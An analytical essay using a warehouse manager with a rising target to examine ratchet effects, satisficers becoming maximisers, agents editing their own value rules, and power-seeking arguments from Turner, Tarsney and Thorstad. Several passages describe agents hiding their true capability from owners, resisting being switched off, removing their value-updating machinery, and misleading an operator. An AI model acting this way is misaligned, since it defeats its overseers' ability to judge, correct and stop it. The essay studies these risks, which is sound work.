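If capacity keeps up, the rule for raising the target determines how fast it rises. With one round a month, a target that starts at 100 and rises by 5 each round reaches 1,000 after 180 rounds, or 15 years, while one that rises by 5% each round gets there in 48 rounds, or four years.

The gap widens as the numbers grow. To grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰, the target that rises by 5% needs about 1,900 rounds, while the one that rises by 5 needs about 2 × 10⁴¹. At one round a month, 1,900 rounds take nearly 160 years, but a computer program running one round a minute would finish them in 32 hours if its capacity could keep up.

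It could not, because the target would by then be 10⁴² crates, which at ten kilograms each would weigh more than the Milky Way. Even if an agent spread out in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of the time, and a target that rises 5% a round eventually outgrows any cubic function. Every real sequence of targets therefore stops rising at some point, even if its rule sets no ceiling.

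That limit alone is not very reassuring, because it can be very high and an exponential target can get near it quickly. At 5% a month, the target passes a stock as heavy as the Earth after about 1,030 months, or 86 years. It passes 150 crates in the ninth month. If the landlord forbids building work, the manager stalls that month with ordinary racks and an error of about five crates. A manager who could always extend the building would have the same target that month and need room for only about five more crates, so the two warehouses would still look almost the same.

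## Whether an agent plans for targets it does not have yet

The manager of the growing warehouse has a target of 100 crates in January, and anyone who knows the rule for raising it can work out that it will be 210 in December. Suppose that in January the landlord offers a one-year lease on the building next door, which has room for 110 more crates, at half of what the lease will cost from the spring. The manager doesn't need the extra room yet. The decision depends on how much the manager already cares about later targets, and the rule doesn't specify how much that is.

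### Four agents with the same targets

Let v(x, r) be the value of achieving x when the target is r. Today's target is r₀, and rₜ is the target t months from now. Four agents could go through exactly the same targets and still want different things today:

- Agent A wants to meet today's target today. It maximises v(x₀, r₀).
- Agent B wants to meet today's target today and in every later month. It maximises the sum of v(xₜ, r₀).
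- Agent C wants to meet each target when it comes. It maximises the sum of v(xₜ, rₜ).
- Agent D wants the target to keep rising. It adds up the raises, and counts a raise only if it has met the target before it.

Later months may count for less in these sums. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, next month counts 95% as much as this month, and the month after that about 90%.

Agent A turns down the lease and does nothing else to make February easier. If it has 95 crates in January and can get the last five by selling its forklift, it sells the forklift. In February it has to move ten more crates by hand.

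Agent B doesn't need room for 210 crates either, though it might rent a corner of the building in case its own roof leaks. Whether it objects to its later targets depends on whether its targets are one-sided or two-sided. If January's target is "at least 100", B can tolerate a rise, because a manager who holds 110 crates in February still holds 100. It would object to a fall, and therefore to a yearly reset, because in December it wants to keep 210 crates permanently and a reset to 100 would let 110 of them go.

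If the target is "exactly 100", every raise is a loss when judged by January's target. Suppose the value is minus the squared error and the manager meets each month's target exactly. The errors, measured from 100, are 10 in February, 20 in March and so on up to 110 in December. Their squares add up to 50,600, so B has a reason to prevent the rise.

A one-sided B may want to prevent the raise too, if a higher target would make its later self reckless. For example, the all-or-nothing agent gave up a safe 1,000 crates for a long shot once its target rose by 1%. Under the old target, that gamble had a 99% chance of ruin, so B would do well to stop the raise or lock up the crates beforehand.

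B's goal also changes every month. In January its goal is to have 100 crates for ever, and in February it is to have 110 for ever, so B may spend February undoing the precautions it took in January. C and D don't have this conflict between earlier and later goals, because their sums include all the targets from the start.

Both C and D take the lease, but they respond differently if the warehouse owner offers to freeze the target at 100 permanently. If all C wants is to avoid falling short, it will gladly accept, because accepting saves the rent. D refuses because a target that never rises is worth nothing to it. D's goal was open-ended from the beginning, and "100 crates" is only its target for January.

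### How much to set aside

The cost of preparing for later targets is easiest to work out when the targets are sums of money. Suppose two agents each have to pay 10 a year forever, starting a year from now, and their savings earn 5% interest. Agent A needs nothing until a payment falls due, and then it needs 10. Agent B wants to be able to make every payment, so it needs 200 now, because 5% of 200 is 10.

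For agent C the answer depends on how fast the payment grows. If it rises by a share g every year, the savings C needs today are

S = 10 / (0.05 − g)

| Yearly growth of the payment | Savings needed today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 3% | 500 |
| 4% | 1,000 |
| 4.9% | 10,000 |
| 5% | no finite sum is enough |

If payments grow by 3% a year, for example, the agent needs savings of 500. These earn 5%, or 25, in the first year, and the agent pays out 10. The remaining 515 is 3% more than it started with, which is exactly what it needs because the next payment is also 3% higher. If payments grow by 5% a year, the savings must grow by 5% to keep up, which takes all the interest and leaves nothing to pay out. A hundred years of payments cost about 952 in today's money, and every further century costs another 952.

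Raises of a fixed size cost much less. If the payment starts at 10 and rises by 1 each time forever, savings of 600 cover all of it, because compound interest outpaces the fixed raises. So an agent that plans ahead can have a target with no ceiling and still need only a finite amount today. For such an agent, whether the target grows faster than the return on its savings matters more than whether the target has a ceiling.

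When the target does outgrow it, C no longer has a goal that is bounded at each moment. This year's payment is 10, but however much C has saved, it would still value having more.

Uncertainty can have much the same effect even if growth stays below 5%. Suppose C does not know the growth rate and thinks every rate from 0% to 5% equally likely. The chance that savings of S will last for ever is then 1 − 200/S. This is 50% with savings of 400, 90% with 2,000 and 99% with 20,000. Because the chance never reaches 100%, C always has a use for more savings, like the manager who had to meet a demand of unknown size.

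Crates in a warehouse earn no interest, but the manager only has to hold them, not use them up. If the target approaches 120, a stock of 120 crates in January is enough for every later month. If the target rises by ten a month, no stock is enough for every later month, so C has to rely on getting more crates later.

### Why a planner may hold back

All this assumes that C cannot influence its targets. Many rules raise the target in response to results, which gives C a reason to achieve less than it could.

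Suppose the manager's score each month is the number of crates in the building minus 90% of the number the month before:

score = xₜ − 0.9·xₜ₋₁

An extra crate this month adds 1 to the present score and takes 0.9 off the next one. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss counts as 0.855 today. The crate is therefore worth 0.145 to C, 14.5% of what it is worth to an agent that ignores the effect. The percentage is the same if the crate stays in the building permanently. It then adds 1 this month and 0.1 in every later month, for a discounted total of 2.9, while an agent that ignores the rising standard would expect 20.

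Since 14.5% is above zero, C takes every crate it can get without effort. It holds back only when crates take effort to handle. Suppose handling x crates subtracts x²/200 points, so that the hundredth crate subtracts about 1 point and earlier ones subtract less. The agent that ignores the effect then stops at 100 crates, while C stops at 14.5.

Economists know this problem from Soviet planning. According to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target in later years, so its manager had less reason to make an effort now. Weitzman modeled this mathematically, with an enterprise that faces many periods and uncertain results and has to weigh the reward for doing well now against harder targets later. His model has no last period, and *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) points out that the size of the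 ratchet effect in the model depends on how much the future matters.

In the warehouse, too, C strives less when it is more patient. An extra crate keeps 55% of its value with a discount factor of 0.5 and 11% with a discount factor of 0.99.

In an extreme case, C may do nothing for months. Suppose the manager compares each month's number with the previous month's full number instead of 90% of it, doesn't discount future scores, and will retire after a year. The twelve scores then add up to the final number of crates minus the initial number, because the months in between cancel out. The manager can leave the building empty until December and fill it then.

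The same structure appears in models of household spending under the name of habit formation. In the linear version, Huang and colleagues explain, satisfaction depends on the gap between present spending and a weighted average of past spending. For a person who foresees the habit, with a discount factor δ and an average that closes a share k of the gap each round, an extra unit of spending keeps this fraction of its value:

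(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δk)

With δ at 0.95, that is 34.5% if the average closes a tenth of the gap and 9.5% if it closes half, so someone who gets used to luxuries quickly has more reason to avoid them.

A personal record is worse because it never falls. If the score is the surplus over the record, a lucky month that beats the record by one crate adds 1 point, then lowers the score by 1 point in every later month. The later losses add up to 19 points, so setting the record is a net loss of 18. If the manager can repeat the result every month, setting the same record is a net gain of 1. C therefore avoids setting records it can't keep matching.

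A person who refuses ever to cut their spending faces a similar choice. At 5% interest, each extra 1 of yearly spending requires 20 in savings, because the spending must continue forever. If this person spends 10 a year and has 300, they must keep 200 in safe investments and can put only the other 100 into risky ones. A windfall of 20 raises their spending by 1. A neighbour may think their wants are modest, although their target will never fall.

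Whether C prefers low targets depends on a detail of the score that made no difference while the agent could not affect the target. Suppose C counts crates up to the target. Meeting a target of 100 then scores 100 and meeting one of 110 scores 110, so C welcomes any raise it can meet. If C counts missing crates instead, meeting either target scores 0, and C prefers the lower one because it takes less work. The two scores differ by exactly r, so they lead to the same choices in any month with a fixed target. A designer who tested them only with fixed targets would not notice that, once the agent can affect r, one score favors raising it and the other favors lowering it.

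### Experiments on holding back

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval ran an experiment with 159 participants in France to test whether people hold back. Some played firms that owned a food stand, and others played talented workers who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers. The firm charged a fee, and the worker chose high or low output. A higher fee works like a higher quota because the worker has to produce more to end up with the same income.

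In the first stage the fee was always low, and a talented worker got 35 points for high output and 22.5 for low output. The firm saw the output but not the talent, and then set the fee for a second stage that lasted twice as long. A talented worker who produced high output in that stage got 70 points with a low fee and 34 with a high one. A worker who revealed their talent through high output in the first stage and then faced the high fee would finish with 69 points, while one who hid it with low output and then got the low fee would finish with 92.5.

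The participants first played a few rounds with no second stage. Where each worker dealt with only one firm, the talented workers chose high output in 65 of 70 cases (93%). When a second stage was to follow, they chose it in only 106 of 280 cases (38%). In the second stage itself, when they no longer had a reason to hold back, they chose it 95% of the time. Holding back was a good decision because firms charged the high fee after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones. At those rates, a worker who concealed their talent could expect about 88 points, against about 72 for one who revealed it.

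The 14 talented workers in these sessions did not all behave alike, which the averages don't show. Nine behaved like agent C, rarely choosing high output in the first stage and doing so mostly in the early rounds. Four always chose high output, as agent A would, but Charness and colleagues think these four had failed to grasp the point. This makes any agent hard to classify, because one that doesn't care about its later targets behaves the same way as one that hasn't noticed them yet. The second may start to plan as soon as it notices them.

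The effect nearly disappeared when workers could choose between firms or firms could choose between workers. With two firms for every worker, talented workers chose high output in all 180 cases, because a firm that raised its fee would lose them to its rival. With two workers for every firm, they chose it in 145 of 164 cases, because a worker who might not be rehired gains little by hiding talent.

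Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, used actual work rather than a food stand on a screen. People stuffed envelopes for a real mailing in two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents per envelope. In one group, anyone who finished more than 29 in the first period got 10 cents per envelope in the second. Workers without such a rule averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. At those speeds, someone who stopped at 29 in the first period and worked at full speed in the second would earn $14.74 altogether, while someone who worked at full speed in both would earn $11.39.

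Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that people held back, but very little when the cut depended on how many people in a group of seven went over 29, because each person could rely on the others to hold back. After three minutes of discussion, the groups held back together. Holding back also made people slower in the second period, probably because they had practised less. So an agent that holds back to keep its target down may also lower its capacity.

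Evidence from companies is less clear. *The Ratchet Effect* draws on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and finds, as earlier research did, that targets go up after good performance. But after good performance, managers also tended to judge the next year's target less difficult, and the paper rejects the idea that the raises punish success. A manager whose target rises by ten crates while their ability rises by fifteen has no reason to hold back. C's incentive depends on how much harder the next target is to meet, and a higher target isn't always harder to meet.

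### Whether a satisficer would turn into a maximiser

A factory manager can influence the planner's rule only through results, but a program that can modify its own code might be able to change the rule directly or replace itself with a different kind of agent.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. His satisficer wants its *expected* number of paperclips to reach some level, say nine, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It could work out a plan to get there, or it could become a maximiser and do the planning as one. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the expected number is at least as high if it becomes a maximiser. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its code is simple, rewriting is the easier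 way to reach nine.

Several readers objected that this shows only that the satisficer *may* become a maximiser, since it has no reason to change if it already expects nine paperclips. A commenter, BruceyB, replied with a case in which it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expected number is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten and expect nine overall, so she has to stop being a satisficer before the coin lands if she is to meet her target in expectation.

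Her trouble comes from deciding one step at a time. Armstrong and others noted in the discussion that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine, without needing to rewrite anything. It would act as a maximiser in this game, but in games where several strategies are good enough, it could still pick any of them.

A rising target would also solve Sally's problem. If winning the toss raised her target to ten, she would refuse the nine of her own accord, and her expected number before the toss would be nine. A satisficer of this kind can therefore have a reason to give itself a ratchet.

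The argument fails for an agent that caps the value of each outcome. If everything above nine counts as nine, Sally scores 8.5 on average whether she takes the nine or waits for the ten, so becoming a maximiser gains her nothing. One commenter preferred this definition because a satisficer that looks only at the expected number would, oddly, be happy with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Armstrong replied that an agent with capped values is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. For a rising target the difference is more than verbal, because only the agent that looks at the expected number has a reason to rewrite itself.

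Another suggestion in the comments was to penalise any excess, which met with the same worry about endless recounting that Bostrom had raised.

Agent C can have a reason of its own to hand over to a maximiser. If C has "at least" targets that rise on a fixed schedule, a maximiser of crates will meet every achievable target without knowing the schedule. But if the targets rise in response to results, a maximiser would drive them up. If C dislikes shortfalls, it would then do better with a successor that stops at the target.

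One reader in the discussion proposed a satisficer that must never let its expected result fall below the threshold in future. The reply was that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because with no new information its estimate could never fall. Agent B avoids this only if it cares about the crates themselves rather than its estimate of them.

### Keeping, removing or editing the rule

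Armstrong's later paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), examines more generally how agents treat changes to their own values. Its agents are supposed to learn their values as they go, for example by asking their programmers. In the main example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks each is equally likely to be the good option, and it can ask before it acts.

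If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present mixture of values. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, which its present values rate at 0.5, or to hear "death" and score 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its later self's actions by its present values. Agents that make this mistake tend to resist any change to their values. Agent B is in the same position, which is why a two-sided B would delete the rule that raises its target.

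An agent can instead judge each later action by the values it will have at the time. That solves the original problem, since asking now scores an average of 2. But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, whereas not asking scores 1.5. So again it doesn't ask, this time to avoid having values that are hard to satisfy.

Agent C is in the same position, and if it can edit its rule, it could do more than freeze its target. If it tries to minimise the number of crates missing, its best target is zero, which it can meet every month with an empty building. If it instead counts crates up to the target, it gains by setting the target far above anything it could achieve. Every crate then counts, so C has become a maximiser.

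To remove the motive for such manipulation, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's actions must not change the probability it expects to assign to each set of values being correct. It can still learn, as long as it can't predict which values the new information will favor; if it already knows what its values will be, it should adopt them now.

A predictable ratchet violates this condition. In January the manager has a target of 100 and knows that it will be 110 in February. If the manager adopted known future targets at once, a target that approaches 120 would jump straight to 120, and under the rule that adds ten a month, no finite target would be high enough. The comparison is limited, though, because Armstrong's condition is for an agent that is learning what was right all along, and a target that rises after a success need not be a better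 estimate of anything.

He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, so he also describes a more direct method, which makes the agent indifferent to the change. When its values switch from u to v, the agent gets a correction:

new value = v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

The last term makes sense only if there is some tiny chance that the switch fails for good. Suppose the manager expects to meet the current target of 100 exactly, for a squared error of 0. The next target is 160 and the building holds 150, so the manager expects a score of −100 after the switch. The correction adds 100, which brings the total to 0, the same as without the new target. If the manager found a way to get a target of 150 instead, the expected score and the correction would both be 0. The manager therefore gains nothing by blocking the change or steering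 it.

Until the switch, this agent plans as if its values would never change. If it can add 5 to its present score now or 8 later, it waits, even when it knows that its values will have changed by then and it will never collect the 8. It plans like agent B but lacks B's motive to interfere. Armstrong regards the agent's lack of strategy about the change as a strength, but he concedes the drawback that it would give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain by its present values.

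D has the clearest reason to protect its rule, though not necessarily in its present form. If D cares about the number of raises and not their size, it can make each raise half the previous one and never need more than 120 crates, even though its goal is open-ended. If D cares about the total rise, it would choose larger raises wherever it can meet the new targets. D counts a raise only after it has met the previous target, since otherwise it could write down a huge number and leave the building empty.

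Neither A nor the indifferent agent has any such stake in the rule. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and might create other agents that lack it. For example, if the manager is one crate short of this month's target, and the computer that calculates next month's target takes up one crate's space, the manager will remove the computer.

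## What each case implies for instrumental convergence and power-seeking

The manager who wants to hold 100 crates for good can still use more space, money and staff than 100 crates require. Roofs leak and suppliers go bankrupt, so a second building, a night guard and some savings make it more likely the crates will be there next month. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips illustrates the same objection to bounded goals, and Thomas Hobbes made the general argument in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people keep seeking power until they die. Even those who don't hope for greater pleasures and could be content with a moderate amount of power seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

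The objection is right about the direction of the incentive. When taking extra resources has no downside, an agent with a fixed target has a small reason to take them and no reason to refuse. How far it will go to get them depends on how much they would help it meet the target.

### How much safety more resources buy

Lump the manager's space, money and staff into one number, K, and suppose that the chance of missing a target of r is

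e^(−K/r)

With a target of 100, every additional 100 units of resources then removes 63% of the remaining risk, much as one more independent backup might. If K is 1,000, ten times the target, the risk is 0.005%, so even unlimited power could reduce it by no more than that. If the target doubles while the resources stay the same, the risk rises to 0.7%. It reaches 8% after a second doubling and 29% after a third, when the target is 800. At that target, the next unit of resources is worth almost 800 times as much to the manager as it was at the start. The target takes nearly six years to get from 100 to 800 if it rises by ten crates a month, and less than two if it rises by 10% a month.

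Resources usually cost something. If each unit costs a millionth of what meeting the target is worth, the manager stops at about 920 units for a target of 100 crates and 5,700 for a target of 800. Once the target passes about 368,000 crates, the manager wants fewer resources as it rises further, and at a million the manager gives up, because success costs far more but is worth no more than before. With the same costs, an agent that values success in proportion to the target wants about 9.2 units for each crate in the target, however high the target is.

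Holding a fixed target for a long time requires surprisingly few extra resources. If the manager faces the same risk every year, keeping the total risk to 1% requires about 9 times the target in resources for a century, 14 times for ten thousand years and 18 times for a million years.

These figures all assume the exponential formula. If the chance of missing the target were r/(r + K), ten times the target would leave a risk of 9%, and the manager would need about 22,000 times the target to reduce it to 0.005%. Risk may fall this slowly when one event, such as a war, can defeat all the safeguards at once.

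Hobbes's people are in a worse position still, because they endanger one another. If two neighbours each need ten times the other's strength to feel safe, no amounts will satisfy both, and whatever one acquires raises what the other needs. Both may want only to go on living as they do now. Their final targets are fixed, but the resources they need escalate like the targets of two managers who each aim for a multiple of the other's result.

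### Seven cases compared

The table applies the usual list of instrumental aims to the cases worked out so far, for targets of the form "at least r" and agents that place no value on a surplus. Each entry gives the agent's reason to pursue the aim, apart from any reserve it wants for safety. The agent's other goals may outweigh that reason.

| Case | Resources | Survival | Keeping its goal | Self-improvement |
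|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target: hold 100 crates | Enough for 100 | While the crates need looking after | Yes | Until 100 is secure |
| Settling target: approaches 120 | Enough for 120 | While the crates need looking after | Little at stake, since the target moves by only 20 | Until 120 is secure |
| Yielding stall: hovers around a capacity of 150 | In months when it fails | While the crates need looking after | Little, since the target comes down by itself | In months when it fails |
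| Holding stall: stays at 160 with a capacity of 150 | Always, for ten more places | Always | Often the reverse, since a lower target would end the shortfall | Always |
| Unlimited rise, unforeseen | A little each month, without limit over time | Until this month's crates are safe | None against raises it doesn't expect | A little each month |
| Unlimited rise, foreseen | Early and in bulk | Yes, for all later targets | Depends on how it scores itself | Yes, though it may hide the results |
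| Improvement as the goal | Enough for the next raise, again and again | Yes, for all later raises | Yes, for the rule that raises the target | Whenever a raise requires it |

If an agent looks only at its present target, its reason to avoid being switched off depends on whether it has met that target. Once it has this month's crates and they are safe until the end of the month, it loses nothing by being switched off. If finding ten more crates takes three days, the owner can switch it off without resistance on 27 days out of 30. In a holding stall, the agent never meets its target, so there are no such days. An agent that was easy to interrupt for years may therefore become hard to interrupt when it reaches its capacity, even though nobody has changed its rule.

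Even an agent that has to hold 100 crates permanently may have little reason to resist being replaced. Suppose the caretaker replacing it has a 1% chance of losing the crates, and the agent has a 0.005% chance. The agent's survival then raises the chance of keeping the crates by only about one percentage point, so a modest penalty for resisting is enough to deter it.

A rule, rather than a wall, may keep the agent at 150 in the holding stall. The rule might be the landlord's ban on building or, for a computer program, a limit on which systems it may use. Such an agent has a constant but finite reason to get round the rule, so a penalty worth more than ten crates a month would outweigh it.

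When the agent foresees the rise, the biggest difference from the standard list of instrumental goals is in goal preservation. On the standard list, an agent resists any change to its goal. But a planner penalized for each missing crate would welcome a freeze on its target, while one rewarded for each crate it holds, up to the target, would resist the freeze.

When targets rise on a fixed schedule, self-improvement helps either planner meet all of them. When they rise in response to results, the planner has a reason to become more capable but also a reason not to show it, like the workers who held back in Charness and colleagues' experiment. An owner who judged the planner's ability by its results would then underestimate it.

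### Counting the ways to survive

The table assumes that the agent's target is known, an assumption the best-known formal arguments for power-seeking try to avoid. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what is best for an agent under most possible goals. In their model, as Thorstad describes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

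Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states and count how many shuffles favour each state. If one state gives access to everything another does, or to an equivalent set under different labels, at least as many shuffles make it more powerful than the other as make it less powerful. Moves that keep more options open also tend to be the best ones. A switched-off agent can't reach any other state, so most shuffles favour staying on.

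This theorem covers only agents that choose optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends its conclusion to satisficers. In the paper's example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can turn left and die at once or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A maximiser survives in the four cases where one of the fruits is worth 10 and dies in the two where death is worth 10.

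Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among the endings that reach its threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Survival is always at least as likely as death. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for every threshold. If the larger set of endings contains n copies of the smaller one, then at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In this example, the two fruits are two copies of a single ending, so n is 2.

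The same example shows the effect of raising the target. With a threshold of 0, all three endings are acceptable, and the satisficer survives with a probability of two-thirds under every assignment. With a threshold of 6, only the ending worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer chooses exactly as the maximiser does. Raising the threshold therefore makes its choice depend more on how it values the endings, but its chance of survival, averaged over the six assignments, is two-thirds at all three thresholds. This follows from symmetry and would also hold for an agent that preferred the worst ending.

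If the threshold is 11, no ending is good enough, so Turner and Tadepalli's definition gives every ending a probability of 0 and does not determine what the agent chooses in a stall. If the agent then takes the ending with the smallest error, it is a maximiser again, with the same average chance of survival.

An agent's ability also matters, because whatever its goal, it can't choose a better option that it is unable to find. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an older learning program called DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to the treasures beyond. A program that explores better can leave when its rewards favour leaving. Turner and Tadepalli call a program retargetable if its behaviour changes with its goal, and they speculate that more impressive training methods will produce more retargetable behaviour. If that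 is right, a target that keeps forcing an agent to extend its abilities also increases the number of goals for which the agent would seek power.

Foresight also affects how often being switched off is the best outcome. An agent with ten two-way choices ahead of it can bring about 1,024 different histories if it stays on, but only one if someone switches it off. If it has preferences about whole histories, and we assign each history a different value at random, being switched off has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being best. For an agent that cares only about the present round, which has a single two-way choice, the chance is 1 in 3.

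Thorstad questions whether such counts have much to do with how real agents behave. He adds a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is also a poor guide to the agent's behaviour outside Dreamland.

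He also objects that an agent could not easily have had the shuffled values. Someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck. Likewise, training may be more likely to produce some arrangements of an agent's values than others. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build misaligned, power-seeking agents.

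This criticism is weaker when an agent's target is known. If an agent needs 800 crates next year, we don't have to shuffle values to see why a bigger building could help.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by the sets of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability for each possible outcome. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely, but not certain, to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

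Survival usually increases power in this sense. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power may expand the set of available lotteries in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this requires a lot of idealisation.

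Gallow has objected that such claims can be true by definition, since an ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up is bound to be useful. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that agents may make sacrifices or run risks to get power. How much risk an agent should accept depends heavily on the height of its target. Suppose the manager can gamble for complete control, which would guarantee success, but is certain to miss the target if the gamble fails. The manager should take the gamble if its chance of failure is smaller than the current chance of missing the target. With resources of 1,000, that current chance is 0.005% for a target of 100 and 29% for a target of 800.

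A rising target can also change the kind of power an agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown, because some agents are easy to please and others are hard. His proof compares a position where the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with one where it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

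For a warehouse, let the ten possible outcomes be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 crates, and let the manager care only about meeting the target. The chances of success are then:

- With a target of 20, they are 100% if the manager can rule out the worst outcome and 92% if the manager can boost a good one.
- With a target of 50, they are 67% either way.
- With a target of 100, they are 11% with the power to rule out an outcome and 25% with the power to boost one.

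Below 50 crates the manager prefers protection against bad luck, and above 50 the manager prefers better odds of an exceptional result. The manager follows the same rule throughout, but someone who had watched the manager buy insurance for years might be surprised by the change in behavior.

Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. An agent that doesn't foresee its next target meets this condition because it is certain, though wrongly, that its utilities will stay the same, so the results apply to it again at each new target. A planner that wants to meet every target when it comes also meets the condition if its utility covers the whole series of targets. The results do not cover an agent that knows it will soon have a different goal and cares only about the one it has now.

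He expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents who have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt has large downsides. In a world with many strong rivals, he thinks the tendency to seek power may predict rather little. A manager with ten times the necessary resources has very good prospects, but no longer does after the target doubles three times.

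### Power to a catastrophic degree

An agent can seek power without harming anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends so deferential that they will order any pizza one of them suggests. Each friend has complete power over the order, and this harms no one. Thorstad argues that the case for an existential risk from AI depends on a much stronger claim than that power is useful or that agents will pursue it. The claim must be that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law.

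Thorstad describes two ways an agent's values might fail to stop it from disempowering humans. The agent might give that harm far too little weight, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might weigh the harm properly but want something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

A target with a cap can prevent swamping. Suppose an agent counts crates only up to its target and treats the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million crates. If it considers only the present month, no plan can gain it more crates than its target, so it will not accept the harm while the target is below a million. The growing warehouse's target takes thousands of years to reach a million.

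The figures are different for a planner. Suppose it counts each month for 95% as much as the one before, and would fail completely without the harm but meet every target with it. If the target rises by ten a month, its current and future targets are worth a total of 5,800 crates in January. Recalculated each month, that total passes a million after about 410 years. If the target rises by 10% a month, each month's target is worth 4.5% more in January's terms than the one before, because 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. The total then has no limit, and the planner would accept the harm in the first month, when its target is 100.

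Giving the agent one point for each target it meets, however high the target is, avoids this. All its later successes together are then worth at most 20 points, so a loss that counts for more than 20 points will always deter it.

None of this helps if the agent underweights harm to humans. Even the manager with a fixed target and ten times the necessary resources would accept human disempowerment for another 0.005% of safety if it gave that disempowerment no weight. A bounded goal limits what the agent can gain, but the agent must also count the harm as a loss for that limit to deter it.

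Thorstad doubts that capable systems will be so badly misaligned. He thinks that systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge are less likely to learn the wrong goals than simple programs, such as one that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys instead. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of what a system would do in the middle of a long task.

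According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that capable agents may tend to keep their options open but need not disempower people as a result. A world with fewer independent people also offers fewer options for dealing with them. Gallow concludes that troubling forms of power-seeking cannot be derived without more substantial assumptions about what agents want. One such assumption is that an agent's target for crates rises by 10% a month. This gives the agent a use for resources, which merely assuming that it has some goal does not, though whether it would harm people to get them still depends on how it values the harm.

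### An agent that ignores what comes after a deadline

A planner that cares about nothing after a fixed date has no reason to pursue targets that fall after that date. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a learning program designed this way. The program has no level of reward at which it stops, but it maximises only the reward for the current episode.

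The program runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. The program could affect the outside world only through the operator, so any power it gained there would come too late to increase its reward for that episode. It may still seek power inside the room, for example by misleading the operator about the quality of its work.

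Suppose such a program manages the growing warehouse in one-month episodes and is rewarded for meeting the target. In January, it gains nothing by recommending a lease that will pay off in the spring. If the episodes last a year and the target rises by 10% each month, it would prepare in January for December's target of 285 crates, but not for the following January's target of 314. The time limit affects only how early the program prepares, so the target can rise at the same rate as before.

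The room must let no information out, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The program must also learn from experience that the outside world can't affect its rewards, and at the start it must give some probability to the true account of its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues point out that a false account could fit the same experience. For example, the program might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory.

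To rule this out, they make the program favour accounts of the world that need little memory to predict events during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies an account's starting probability by β, a number below 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units cut that probability to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. They assume that an accurate account needs more memory if it also has to track how outside events affect the rewards. They are still some way from testing this assumption, but as a first check they found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

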